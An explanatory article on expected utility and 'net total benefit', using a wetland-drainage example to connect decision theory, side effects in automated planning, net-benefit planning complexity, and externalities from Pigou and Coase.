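# Net total benefit and expected utility: is a goal worth pursuing for the agent and for everything it affects?

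## What are expected utility, a goal and a side effect?

Net total benefit measures whether a goal is worth pursuing, counting its effects on everyone and everything, not just on the agent pursuing it. It is the sum of the expected gains and losses for all of them, compared with not pursuing the goal. The term has no single standard definition. The measure combines parts of decision theory (the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain), welfare economics, ethics and automated planning (the branch of computer science that studies programs that work out courses of action).

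Suppose a farmer drains a marsh to grow wheat, and the wheat brings in more than the drainage costs. The marsh used to hold back floodwater, so the village downstream now floods more often. The birds that nested in the reeds have gone. The farmer has gained, but his surroundings may have lost more than he gained. To find out, we need a number for how good an outcome is and a way to account for uncertain outcomes. We also need to distinguish clearly between the farmer's goal and the other effects of his project.

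### Utility and expected utility

An agent is whoever or whatever makes a choice, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a given being, or how good it is by that being's preferences. The two can differ, as when a soldier chooses a painful death to save her comrades, giving up her own welfare for the outcome she most wants. According to the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, until the early twentieth century most people understood utility as a psychological quantity, often the degree of pleasure and the absence of pain. Utilitarians, who judge an act by the total utility it produces, now mostly use the word to mean welfare. In the theory of rational choice, it usually means whatever motivates the agent, selfish or not. Utility also differs from money, since a thousand pounds has more utility for a poor man than for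 a rich one.

Most choices lead to one of several outcomes, and the agent cannot be sure which. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome's probability as its weight:

EU = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, u₁ is its utility, and so on for the other outcomes. If a plan has a 0.8 chance of an outcome with utility 10 and a 0.2 chance of an outcome with utility −5, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 8 − 1 = 7. This figure is an average for comparing options, and neither outcome has a utility of 7. An agent who maximises expected utility chooses this plan over a guaranteed utility of 6 but rejects it for a guaranteed utility of 8.

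Such an average makes sense only if the distances between the numbers mean something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example where they don't. Suppose one coin toss decides between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But if the numbers show only the order of the outcomes, we could replace 5 with 10, since that outcome would still rank highest. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second toss would look better, although nobody's preferences have changed.

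We can use lotteries to measure how far apart outcomes are in someone's preferences, which a ranking alone doesn't show. Suppose someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives her either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she is indifferent between the two options. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

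### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

That measurement takes it for granted that people rate a lottery by its average utility. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what an agent's preferences must be like for this to hold. They set out four axioms, or conditions, on how the agent ranks options, lotteries among them:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
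- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent mixes each of them with the same chance of some third option C.

Continuity can look doubtful when A is death, B is carrying on as before and C is a gain of ten dollars. Many people think no chance of dying, however small, is worth ten dollars. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a very small chance of death. Critics also dispute independence, because in some well-known cases people violate it without seeming irrational.

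The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the options as the agent does. The proof builds this function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, every outcome in between is as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then allows each outcome in a complicated lottery to be replaced with its matching simple lottery, until only the best and worst outcomes remain. The overall chance of the best outcome is then the expected utility of the original lottery, and the agent prefers a higher chance to a lower one. The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything or consciously wish to maximise expected utility, and it does not restrict what the agent may care about.

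The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has to be at 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. Preferences determine everything about a utility function except its unit and zero point, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. So a utility of 7 means nothing by itself, and we can't tell from two people's utility functions alone which of them gains more from a holiday in Cardiff. This is a problem for a measure that adds up the gains of many beings.

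Von Neumann and Morgenstern also assumed lotteries with known odds, but the odds are rarely known in real choices. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have good weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge whether they apply to that day. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954. He proved that if an agent's preferences meet a longer list of axioms, they determine both a utility function for her desires and a probability function for her beliefs. The chance of a flood in the farmer's calculation is therefore his own estimate, which may be wrong.

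### A goal is cruder than a utility function

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent sets out to bring about and either reaches or does not, whereas a utility function grades every outcome. Russell and Norvig (1995) illustrate the difference in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* with an automated taxi. Many routes achieve the goal of taking the passenger to her destination, but some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others. They write that goals provide only a "crude distinction" between happy and unhappy states. When two goals conflict, such as speed and safety, the goals themselves don't determine how much of one to give up for the other. Goals are also of little help when an agent could aim at several things and can be sure of none, since it then has to weigh the chance of success against how much each goal matters.

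In classical planning, a program receives a description of the starting state, a list of possible actions and a goal, and any plan that ends with the goal true is as good as any other. When outcomes are uncertain, the natural extension is to pick the plan with the highest probability of reaching the goal. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, conclude that this is equivalent to picking the plan with the highest expected utility only if utility takes just two values, a high one for every outcome in which the goal holds at the end and a low one for every other outcome.

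A little algebra shows why two values are enough. Write H for the utility of success, L for the utility of failure and p for the probability of success. Then

EU = p × H + (1 − p) × L = L + p × (H − L)

Since H is greater than L, expected utility rises whenever p rises, so the two rules always lead to the same plan. With H at 10, L at −5 and p at 0.8, the formula gives 7, as in the earlier example.

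When some ways of achieving a goal are worth more than others, the plan most likely to achieve it can differ from the plan with the highest expected utility. Suppose the farmer can dig shallow ditches, with a 0.8 chance of a dry field, or deep ones, with a 0.9 chance. Success is worth 10 to him with shallow ditches but only 4 with deep ones, because deep ditches cost most of the profit. Failure is worth −5 either way. The shallow ditches therefore have an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and the deep ones 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−5) = 3.1. A planner given only the goal "the field is dry" would still choose the deep ditches, because they are more likely to achieve it.

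Haddawy and Hanks list "incidental costs and benefits" among the things a bare goal leaves out. If two plans are equally likely to reach the goal and one uses fewer resources, the goal gives the agent no reason to prefer it. So they gave the agent a utility function with one term for each goal and another for what they call residual attributes. In its simplest form the function is a weighted sum, and the ratio between two weights shows how much of one thing the agent will give up for another. Their examples of residual attributes are time, fuel, wear and tear on equipment, and money, which are mostly losses to the agent itself. The same term could cover any other effect of a plan, such as a flooded village, but only if whoever writes the function thinks of that effect and includes it.

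Planning researchers still use goals for good practical reasons. Goals are easier to communicate than utility functions, and they give a program something to work backwards from. Haddawy and Hanks looked at 67 papers from 1990s planning conferences that reported actual algorithms and defined success clearly, and 55 of them used simple goals that are either reached or not. One advantage they mention is that a goal defines what is relevant to the problem, so the program can ignore the rest. That saves a great deal of work, but it is also why the farmer's plan ignores the village.

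### The environment and side effects

The environment is everything outside the agent that its pursuit of a goal can affect, including people, other agents, animals and ecosystems. This is wider than the everyday sense, which is more clearly called the "natural environment". For the taxi, Russell and Norvig list roads, other traffic, pedestrians and customers. The passenger is therefore also part of the environment, even though the trip is for her benefit.

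A side effect is a consequence of pursuing a goal that is not part of the goal. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) warn that executing plans without regard to such consequences can end in catastrophe. They define side effects formally using fluents, which are statements about the world that can change between true and false. Under their definition, a fluent is a side effect of a plan if it is true after the plan and was neither true at the start nor part of the goal. The same goes for a statement that was true at the start and has become false. If the farmer's goal is a dry field, then "the village floods in spring" is a side effect because it has become true, and "birds nest in the reeds" is one because it has become false. Whether the flood is a side effect depends on how the goal is worded. If the farmer had set out to get a dry field and keep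 the village safe, the flood would count as a failure to reach his goal.

Under this definition, a side effect can be good or bad. If draining the marsh also rids the village of mosquitoes, that is a side effect too, and it counts as a positive term in the sum. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* uses a similar definition and explicitly includes both kinds. It also ties side effects to changes in the real world rather than in the planner's model of it, so a plan can have side effects that the planner never predicted if the model is inaccurate.

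Some side effects happen only some of the time. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot that pushes a box, occasionally slips, and scratches the wall in 20% of the slips. If we assume it slips once in ten pushes, the chance of a scratch is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per push. If a scratch lowers the wall owner's utility by 50 units, her expected loss is 1 unit per push. The robot may well detect the scratch with its sensors and still have no information that scratches are unwelcome. Harm like this, which doesn't stop the box from arriving, is common, and designers typically find it hard to identify in advance. The success rate would not reveal it either, since a robot that scratches the wall can deliver as many boxes as one that does not.

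### "Rational" in the instrumental sense

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes people as instrumentally rational insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends. Flicking a switch is a means to lighting a room because it causes the light, and registering for a conference is a means to attending it because attendees must register. An action can also be a means if it has only some chance of helping. A sufficient means may still be a poor choice because of its drawbacks. For example, someone who ought to take a job in Alaska presumably ought not to fly there if the ticket costs more than the job pays and a merchant ship offers free passage.

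Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how to choose means when outcomes are uncertain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires anything beyond suitable means. Instrumental rationality takes the agent's ends as given. If a person wants to reduce animal suffering and knows that eating less meat would do it, eating less meat makes sense. Draining the marsh may also make sense for a farmer who cares only about a good harvest, whatever happens to the village.

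## How is the net total benefit of pursuing a goal calculated?

To find out whether draining the marsh is worth it once the village counts too, we have to work out what the drainage does to each being it affects, and then combine the results. Write G for the goal. For each being i, take its expected utility if the agent pursues G and subtract its expected utility if the agent does not. Multiply the difference by a weight, wᵢ, and add up the results for everyone:

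N(G) = Σ wᵢ × [EUᵢ(agent pursues G) − EUᵢ(agent does not pursue G)]

The sign Σ means "add up over every i", and N(G) is the net total benefit. If all the weights are 1, equal gains count equally, whoever receives them. This assumes that the utility of different beings can be measured on a common scale, and both the scale and the weights need separate justification.

We subtract the expected utility without the pursuit because people would face some gains and losses anyway. Suppose a household already has a 0.05 chance of a flood, a flood would reduce its utility by 40 units, and the drainage raises the chance to 0.15. The household's expected loss rises from 2 units to 6, so the drainage accounts for only 4 of the 6. What would happen without the pursuit isn't always obvious, but we assume for now that the agent would leave things as they are.

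It helps to keep the agent apart from everyone else. The agent's part, A(G), is the change in the agent's own expected utility. The outside part, O(G), is the weighted sum of the changes for everyone and everything else. Then

N(G) = A(G) + O(G)

The agent's own utility has a weight of 1 here, so each other weight is how much a unit of someone else's utility counts compared with a unit of the agent's.

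### Draining a wetland, step by step

Suppose a landowner wants to drain a wetland and grow crops on it. The calculation starts from a plan, because the benefits and harms depend partly on how he pursues the goal. Ditches and pumps might both dry the field, but they might cost different amounts and send different amounts of water downstream. Say he chooses ditches.

The next step is to list everyone the ditches could affect: the landowner, a merchant who would buy the grain, twenty households downstream, and the birds that nest in the wetland. The sum should count each effect once. The merchant's payment for the grain is a gain to the landowner and a loss to the merchant, so the merchant gains only what the grain is worth to him beyond its price.

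Then the landowner estimates that the crops have a 0.8 chance of succeeding. Success would be worth 100 to him, but digging loses him 30 whether or not anything grows, so he ends up 70 better off if the crops succeed and 30 worse off if they fail. His part is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × (−30) = 50. The loss from a failed attempt is easy to forget, and leaving it out would raise the figure to 56.

The buyer gains 10 if the crops succeed and nothing otherwise. The ditches carry water away quickly even if the crops fail, so each household faces a 0.1 greater chance of a flood loss of 40 in either case. With all weights at 1, the sum looks like this:

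| Who is affected | Calculation | Change in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | 0.8 × 100 − 30 | +50 |
| Grain buyer | 0.8 × 10 | +8 |
| Twenty households | 20 × 0.1 × (−40) | −80 |
| Nesting birds | no value given | unknown |
| Total without the birds | 50 + 8 − 80 | −22 |

So A(G) is 50, O(G) is 8 − 80 = −72, and N(G) is −22. The landowner gains and the total is still negative.

Each household has an expected loss of only 4, less than a tenth of what the landowner gains, so whether the total is positive depends on the number of households. With fourteen households the total would be +2, and with fifteen it would be −2. The total also depends on the flood estimate. If the extra chance of a flood were estimated at 0.07 instead of 0.1, the households' combined expected loss would fall to 56 and the total would again be +2. A landowner and a villager who agree on every value in the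 table could therefore still disagree about the sign of the total if they estimate the chance of a flood differently.

The figure of −80 is the same whether the houses flood separately or all at once, because expected losses add up even when the events are connected. If one flood would hit all twenty houses, there is an extra 0.1 chance of losing 800, which is also an expected loss of 80.

Nobody has yet worked out a number for the birds, so their cell is empty rather than zero. As long as the birds only stand to lose, including them would push the total further below −22, so the gap doesn't affect its sign. If the other rows had come to +22, the missing value could have made the total negative.

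### Adding up by person, by outcome or by goal

The philosopher Paul Weirich argues in *Group Utility Analysis* (2001) that an action's utility for a group is the sum of its utilities for the members, once those utilities are on a common scale. His example is a new safety standard. Some people benefit from fewer injuries, while others gain nothing personally but still share the cost.

Weirich breaks a group's utility down by the people affected, their goals, and the possible outcomes. His chapter *Expected Utility Analysis* uses the example of a safety standard that may or may not reduce injuries at work. The standard's utility for each person is a weighted average over such possibilities. The table above applies this method to the wetland, one person at a time.

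We can also calculate the wetland project's total one outcome at a time. If the crops succeed, the landowner gains 70, the buyer gains 10, and the households have an expected loss of 80, for a total of 0. If the crops fail, the landowner loses 30 and the households still have an expected loss of 80, for a total of −110. Weighting these totals by their probabilities gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−110) = −22, as before. The order of addition doesn't affect the result, but this version makes it easier to see that even a guaranteed harvest would only bring the total up to zero, so reducing the flood risk might make the project worthwhile, but using better seeds to make the harvest more reliable would not.

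Splitting a total by goal is useful when the evidence for each part comes from a different source. A household's flood loss of 40 might be 30 for damage to the house and 10 for weeks of living elsewhere. An insurer could help estimate the damage, but we'd have to ask the residents how bad the weeks away were.

People may also disagree about the probabilities. In *Group Decisions and Decisions for a Group*, Weirich (1991) considered a professional who decides on a group's behalf, using her own probabilities but the group's utilities. A flood engineer deciding for the valley would then use her own estimate of the extra risk and the residents' view of how bad a flood would be.

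That division of labour has limits. In *Application to Trustee Decisions*, Weirich (2001) points out that parents often override both the beliefs and the goals of their children. A parent may choose a school that will develop a child's musical talent, although the child mainly wants to go where his friends go. Whoever fills in a row of the table has to decide whether its number measures what the being prefers or what is good for that being.

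In the 1991 paper, Weirich multiplied each member's utility by that member's power in the group. This could reverse the result for the wetland. If the landowner had twice the power of anyone else, his gain would count as 100, and the total would be 100 + 8 − 80 = 28. A power-weighted sum may well predict what a group would agree to after bargaining. But it seems a strange way to find out whether the drainage does more good than harm, because the households lose just as much however little power they have.

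Either version covers only the group's members. If the group is an upstream farmers' association, neither version counts the households. Net total benefit includes, at least in principle, everything the pursuit affects.

### Measures that count only the agent's costs

Researchers in automated planning have worked out this kind of sum mostly from one agent's point of view. The utility model of Haddawy and Hanks, which has a term for each goal and another for residual attributes such as fuel and money, comes close to A(G). They assign utility to a "chronicle", a complete description of how the world develops while the agent carries out the plan and afterwards. A plan's expected utility is the average over the chronicles it might lead to, so it automatically includes what the agent loses in a failed attempt. The landowner spends 30 in both of his chronicles but harvests a crop in only one, and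 the average is again 50.

The model includes only what is "of value to the decision maker". If the landowner doesn't mind flooding his neighbours, their losses don't change the total, however large they are.

Another line of work has a name that is easily confused with net total benefit. In net-benefit planning, which van den Briel, Nigenda and colleagues (2004) set out in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning*, a program may reach some of its goals and skip others. Benton, Do and Kambhampati (2008), in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, define the quantity to maximise as

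net benefit = total utility of the goals reached − total cost of the actions taken

The utility of a goal is what it is worth to the user of the program. The cost of an action is the time, fuel or other resources it consumes. Neither term includes harm to third parties. The model also has no probabilities, because every action has exactly the effects listed in its description. The landowner's project would score 100 − 30 = 70.

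Every goal is optional, so doing nothing is a valid plan. Aghighi and Jonsson (2014) note in *Oversubscription Planning* that this empty plan always has a net benefit of at least 0. A planner that finds the best plan will therefore never pick one with a negative net benefit.

The mathematics allows a designer to add goals that matter to other people. Goal utilities can't be negative in this model, so the designer has to represent a harm as the loss of something worth keeping. Suppose the designer adds the goal "the village is no more likely to flood than now" and gives it a utility of 80. Ignoring the grain buyer, doing nothing then scores 80 and draining the wetland scores 70, so the planner leaves the wetland alone.

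### Finding the best plan

Calculating N(G) takes only a few multiplications once the plan is fixed and all the estimates are available. Choosing the plan is harder, because 20 optional goals can be combined into over a million possible sets, and there may be many ways to achieve the goals in each set.

This doesn't matter in a case Aghighi and Jonsson describe, where the agent can take any action at any time and each action changes only one thing. The planner can go through the goals one at a time, find the lowest-cost action for each, and keep the goal if it is worth more than that cost. A computer can do this quickly even when there are many goals.

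If an action can change two things at once, the problem becomes NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses actions that each achieve one goal but can, as a side effect, spoil something that was already as the user wanted it. Under the same restrictions, it is still easy to find out whether some plan achieves all the goals, so the difficulty comes from deciding which goals are worth the damage.

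Without such restrictions, net-benefit planning is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve it with memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the problem's size, though perhaps not in any reasonable time, and it is as hard as any problem that can be solved within that memory limit. Classical planning, in which the program must reach every goal, is also PSPACE-complete.

*Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) credits Keyder and Geffner with showing in 2009 that goal utilities which simply add up are easy to "compile away". If the utility of every skipped goal is treated as a cost, the plan with the lowest total cost is also the plan with the highest net benefit. A program that can only minimise costs can therefore find that plan.

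*On the Computational Complexity of Partial Satisfaction Planning* (2025) later examined whether simpler versions of the problem are easier to solve. It puts a moderate limit on the total cost of a plan and treats the task as finding the best achievable value. It compares net-benefit planning with over-subscription planning, where the agent tries to achieve as much as possible within a fixed budget. If all goals are worth the same and all actions cost the same, over-subscription planning drops to an easier class of problems, but net-benefit planning stays in the same class. So a designer who gives every goal and every action a standard value, perhaps because real values are hard to obtain, doesn't make net-benefit planning any easier in the worst case.

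Finding a nearly optimal plan can also be hard. In *Inapproximability of STRIPS Planning*, Tan and Grastien (2026) study programs that try to reach as many goals as possible. For one very restricted kind of problem, they prove that no fast method can guarantee reaching more than 7/8 of the best possible number of goals, unless fast methods exist for all NP-complete problems. They don't deal with net benefit directly, but if every goal is worth 1 and every action has zero cost, the net benefit is the number of goals reached, so the same limit applies to net benefit.

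These results concern the hardest cases, and ordinary ones can be much easier. Van den Briel and colleagues compared two planners that search by rules of thumb with one based on integer programming, a more exact method. The rule-of-thumb planners produced plans of comparable quality with a small fraction of the computing effort. Benton and colleagues built a planner for problems where all goals are optional, so every partial plan is already valid. It keeps the best plan found so far and improves on it until it finishes or runs out of time.

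### Goals that share costs

Someone living in the country has two errands in town. Each is worth 10 to her, and the trip itself is worth −15. Each errand alone has a net benefit of −5, so if she judged them one at a time, she would stay home. Doing both on one trip has a net benefit of 20 − 15 = 5. Adding the two separate net benefits would give −10, so the net total benefit of a set of goals isn't, in general, the sum of the net total benefits of its members.

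In a delivery example from Benton and colleagues, a goal that would bring a loss on its own is worth pursuing as part of a longer route. A truck at A carries three packages and can deliver one to each of three places out of four. A delivery is worth 50 at B, 100 at C, 300 at D and 100 at E. Driving from A to E costs 120, so delivering only to E would bring a loss of 20. Yet the best plan goes from A to C to D to E. The three legs cost 90, 200 and 50, and the deliveries are worth 500, which leaves 160. Going on to E from D costs 50, so that delivery adds 50 to the net benefit.

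B, by contrast, is only 40 from A, so a delivery there would bring a profit of 10 on its own. The best plan still leaves it out, because there are only three packages and delivering them to other places brings more profit.

Harms can depend on each other in the same way. Suppose a valley has two wetlands, and either one is enough to hold back the floodwater. Draining one benefits its owner by 50 and harms nobody. Draining both benefits the owners by 100 between them but harms the village by 150, so the net total is −50. If both owners plan to drain their wetlands and each assumes the other won't, each will wrongly calculate a net total of +50.

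In these examples, only the costs or harms of a goal depend on what else happens. Sometimes the value of one goal also depends on whether another is achieved. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of a truck that has to be both fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m. They treat this as a single goal with two parts, since either part is presumably worth little without the other. They distinguish it from a case in which a truck has to be clean and at a depot by noon, but the only road there is muddy. The mud makes achieving both less likely, but each may still be worth just as much without the other.

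Simple addition is valid only under a rather strong condition, which Haddawy and Hanks illustrate with wealth and fame. Suppose one coin toss makes a person either poor and famous or rich and anonymous, and another makes her either poor and anonymous or rich and famous. Both gambles give her an even chance of wealth and an even chance of fame. If she cares how wealth and fame are combined, the two gambles aren't equally good for her, and her preferences can't be represented by adding one number for wealth to another for fame.

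In *Planning with Goal Utility Dependencies*, Do, Benton and colleagues built two planners for goals whose utilities depend on each other. Their utility function still adds up terms, but a term can cover a group of goals instead of a single one. For example, one term could cover the truck being both fuelled and loaded. But someone has to work out which goals belong together and how much each combination is worth.

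### A better use of the same means

A positive total doesn't show that a goal is the best one to pursue. Suppose the landowner considers draining only half of the wetland. Success would be worth 60 to him and 5 to the grain buyer, its chance would still be 0.8, and the work would cost 20. Each household's chance of a flood would rise by only 0.02. The landowner's part is 0.8 × 60 − 20 = 28, the buyer's is 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the households' is 20 × 0.02 × (−40) = −16. The total is 16, again not counting the birds.

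Half-draining the wetland beats leaving it alone, if the birds don't lose more than 16. But perhaps the landowner could instead use the same workers and season to plant an orchard on higher ground, for a total of 25. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up, which here is 25. Compared with the orchard rather than with doing nothing, half-draining has a total of 16 − 25 = −9.

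With a limited budget, even picking the project with the highest total can be a mistake. Suppose the landowner has 30 to spend, and the orchard would take all of it and have a total of 25 after costs. He could instead mend a footbridge and clear a stream for 15 each. Each of these has a total of 14 after costs, so doing both gives 28, which is more than the orchard.

Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, in which someone has to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. *In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Katz and Mirkis) uses it to compare the two kinds of planning when the goals are unconnected. Net-benefit planning is then easy, because the planner can judge each goal separately by whether it is worth more than it costs. Over-subscription planning remains NP-complete, because all the goals compete for the same budget. Standard methods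 still work well unless the budget is an enormous number, so the landowner is more likely to have overlooked an option, such as the footbridge, than to be unable to calculate the best combination.

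## When does maximising one's own expected utility also maximise the total?

Draining the wetland brings the landowner a gain of 50 and has a total of −22, so a landowner who looks only at his own gain will drain it. That makes expected utility maximisation look like a selfish rule, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow an agent to care about anything, including other people. Suppose a landowner's utility function is the weighted sum of how things go for everyone, himself included:

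U = Σ wᵢ × uᵢ

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Pursuing G therefore changes the agent's expected utility by the weighted sum of everyone's changes, which is the net total benefit, N(G).

Like the selfish landowner, this one chooses the option with the highest expected utility, but he leaves the wetland alone. The two men differ only in what their utility functions contain. His own uᵢ must cover only how things go for him personally, since otherwise the sum would be defined in terms of itself. The figure of 50 measures utility in this narrower sense.

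Few people care about everyone equally. For those who don't, whether an action that benefits them also increases the total depends on how it affects others.

### Four combinations of gain and loss

Cipolla, in *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity*, a satirical essay, sorts actions with a diagram. The horizontal axis shows what the agent gains or loses, and the vertical axis shows what other people gain or lose. That makes four fields:

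| | Others gain | Others lose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gains | Intelligent | Bandit |
| Agent loses | Helpless | Stupid |

On the diagonal line from the top left to the bottom right of the diagram, the total is zero because one side gains exactly what the other loses. Cipolla's "perfect bandit", who steals 100 pounds and does no further harm, is on this line. Actions above the line raise the total, and actions below it lower the total.

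The wetland owner gains 50 and the others lose 72, so he is a bandit below the line. If he drained only half the wetland, he would gain 28 and the others would lose 12 between them, so he would still be a bandit but above the line.

When the choice is whether to act, the agent's gain and the total always have the same sign in the intelligent and stupid fields. They have opposite signs for bandits below the line, who act although the total falls, and for the helpless above it. Suppose restoring an old marsh upstream would leave the landowner 10 worse off but spare the village an expected loss of 25. The total would be +15, but a selfish landowner wouldn't restore the marsh.

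With more than two options, the two goals can conflict even if nobody loses. One plan might bring the agent 10 and the others 1, while another brings him 9 and the others 20. He picks the first, with a total of 11, although the second has a total of 29. So maximising his own utility maximises the total only if the plan that is best for him also has the highest total.

### Costs that the agent does not pay

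The landowner takes the cost of labour and tools for his ditches into account because he pays for them, but he doesn't pay for the floods. A loss that an agent imposes on others without paying for it is an external cost. The economist Arthur Pigou, quoted by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), described how such costs arise. One person provides a paid service to a second and incidentally helps or harms other people, who can't be made to pay for the help or can't get compensation for the harm. Here the paid service is growing grain for the merchant, and the households downstream bear the incidental harm.

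Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* distinguishes the private net product of an investment, which goes to the investor, from its social net product, which also includes the effects on everyone else. People invest where the private return is highest. If an extra £100 would earn an investor £6 in drainage and £5 in an orchard, the investor chooses drainage. If the drainage also costs the village £4, society gains only £2 from it and would have gained £5 from the orchard. Self-interest puts money to its best use for society only where the private and social returns are the same.

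External costs can even leave everyone who causes them worse off. Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra animal is worth 1 to its owner, but it eats grass the other animals need, so each of the ten herders loses 0.2. The owner still gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, but the other nine lose a combined 1.8, and the total falls by 1.

Each herder is 0.8 better off if he adds an animal, whatever the others do, so all ten add one. Each then gains 1 from his own animal and loses 10 × 0.2 = 2 from the ten extra animals together, so he ends up at −1. If nobody had added an animal, they would all have stayed at 0. This is often called the tragedy of the commons. No herder has miscalculated, and a herder who held back on his own would end up worse off, at −1.8.

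Whether an extra animal raises the total depends on the number of herders. With only four herders and the same loss per herder, the losses would add up to 0.8 and the total would rise by 0.2. If one person owned the whole pasture and all the animals on it, he would bear the full loss of 2 and wouldn't add the animal.

### Caring about the people affected

A landowner who cares somewhat about others can count each unit of their utility as w units of his own. Draining the wetland is then worth 50 − 72w to him, so he leaves it alone if w is more than 50/72, or about 0.69.

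If he also has the option of draining only half the wetland, less concern is enough to change his plan. Draining half is worth 28 − 12w to him, which is more than the 50 − 72w he gets from draining all of it once w is above about 0.37. A landowner with a weight of 0.5 would drain half, which is also the better plan for the total.

Partial concern for others can still lead an agent to choose a plan that lowers the total. If he gives others' gains and losses a weight of 0.8 relative to his own, he would go ahead with a project that brought him 50 and left others 60 worse off, because 50 − 0.8 × 60 = 2, although the total is −10. Only a weight of 1 guarantees that he ranks every plan by its total, assuming the total gives everyone equal weight.

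How much an agent's concern helps others also depends on what the agent knows. A kind landowner who doesn't know that the marsh holds back floodwater will drain it as readily as a selfish one.

### Making the landowner pay

Another approach is to change what the landowner pays rather than his motives. A Pigouvian tax makes a producer pay for the social costs he imposes, as Conversable Economist's *Pigouvian taxes and bounties* (2017) explains. Assume that a unit of money is worth a unit of utility to everyone. The charge for draining the wetland is then 80 for the floods minus 8 for the grain buyer's gain, or 72. Draining would leave the landowner with 50 − 72 = −22, which equals the total, so even a purely selfish landowner has a reason to leave the wetland alone. The charge doesn't change the total, because whoever receives the money gains what the landowner pays.

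The charge has to vary with the harm. Half-draining would cost the others 12, so a charge of 12 would leave the landowner with 16, and he would choose that plan. A flat charge of 72 for any drainage would stop the good plan along with the bad one. For a project that benefits others, such as restoring the marsh upstream, the landowner would need a payment instead of a charge.

The authority setting the charge has to know what everyone except the landowner gains and loses. It doesn't have to know what the wheat is worth to him, since he can compare that with the charge himself. Suppose the authority thinks the extra chance of a flood is 0.05 when it is really 0.1. It will put the flood losses at 40 and set the charge at 32. The landowner will keep 18 and drain the wetland, although the total is −22. The charge also leaves out the birds' loss until somebody puts a number on it.

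Pigou himself had little faith that governments would get this right, according to Knowledge Problem's *Pigou As Public Choice Economist, Not a Pigouvian*. On this reading, he expected politicians to get the sums wrong, write loopholes for favoured groups and look for ways to raise more revenue.

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) objects that a charge equal to the damage can lead to a poor result even when the damage estimate is correct, because the people harmed may have a cheaper way to avoid the damage. In one example, a farmer's crop costs $10 to grow and sells for $12, a profit of $2. A neighbour's cattle would trample $3 worth of it. The cheapest solution is for the farmer to leave that land unplanted, which loses only the $2 profit.

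Suppose the households downstream could keep the water out with an embankment that costs 15 in all. Draining the wetland and building the embankment would then give a net total benefit of 50 + 8 − 15 = 43. A charge of 72, based on the floods that would happen without an embankment, would prevent that gain.

Coase saw harm as reciprocal. Protecting the households harms the landowner, just as letting him drain the wetland harms the households, and "the problem is to avoid the more serious harm". He also thought both sides cause the damage, since the flood losses require both the ditches and the houses. His point was about who can prevent the loss most cheaply, not about whether the victims are to blame or who ought to pay.

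### Striking a bargain

Coase's alternative was to let the people involved negotiate. His example was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. Adding a third steer to the herd would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is legally liable, he has to pay the farmer $3 in compensation. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 not to add the steer, so he gives up $3 by adding it. The third steer costs him $3 either way, and the herd ends up the same size.

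We can apply this to the wetland, assuming that the only choice is to drain all of it or none and that nobody can build an embankment. If the landowner has a legal right to drain, the households can pay him not to. The drainage is worth 50 to him, and the grain buyer might offer up to 8 more to keep the project alive, so the households have to offer more than 58. Their expected losses total 80. If each household pays 3 to avoid an expected loss of 4, the landowner receives 60 and leaves the wetland alone.

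If the households have a legal right to prevent the drainage, the landowner would have to pay them at least 80 for permission. He and the buyer can raise only 58, so again the wetland stays. The law changes the landowner's income by 60 but doesn't affect what happens to the land.

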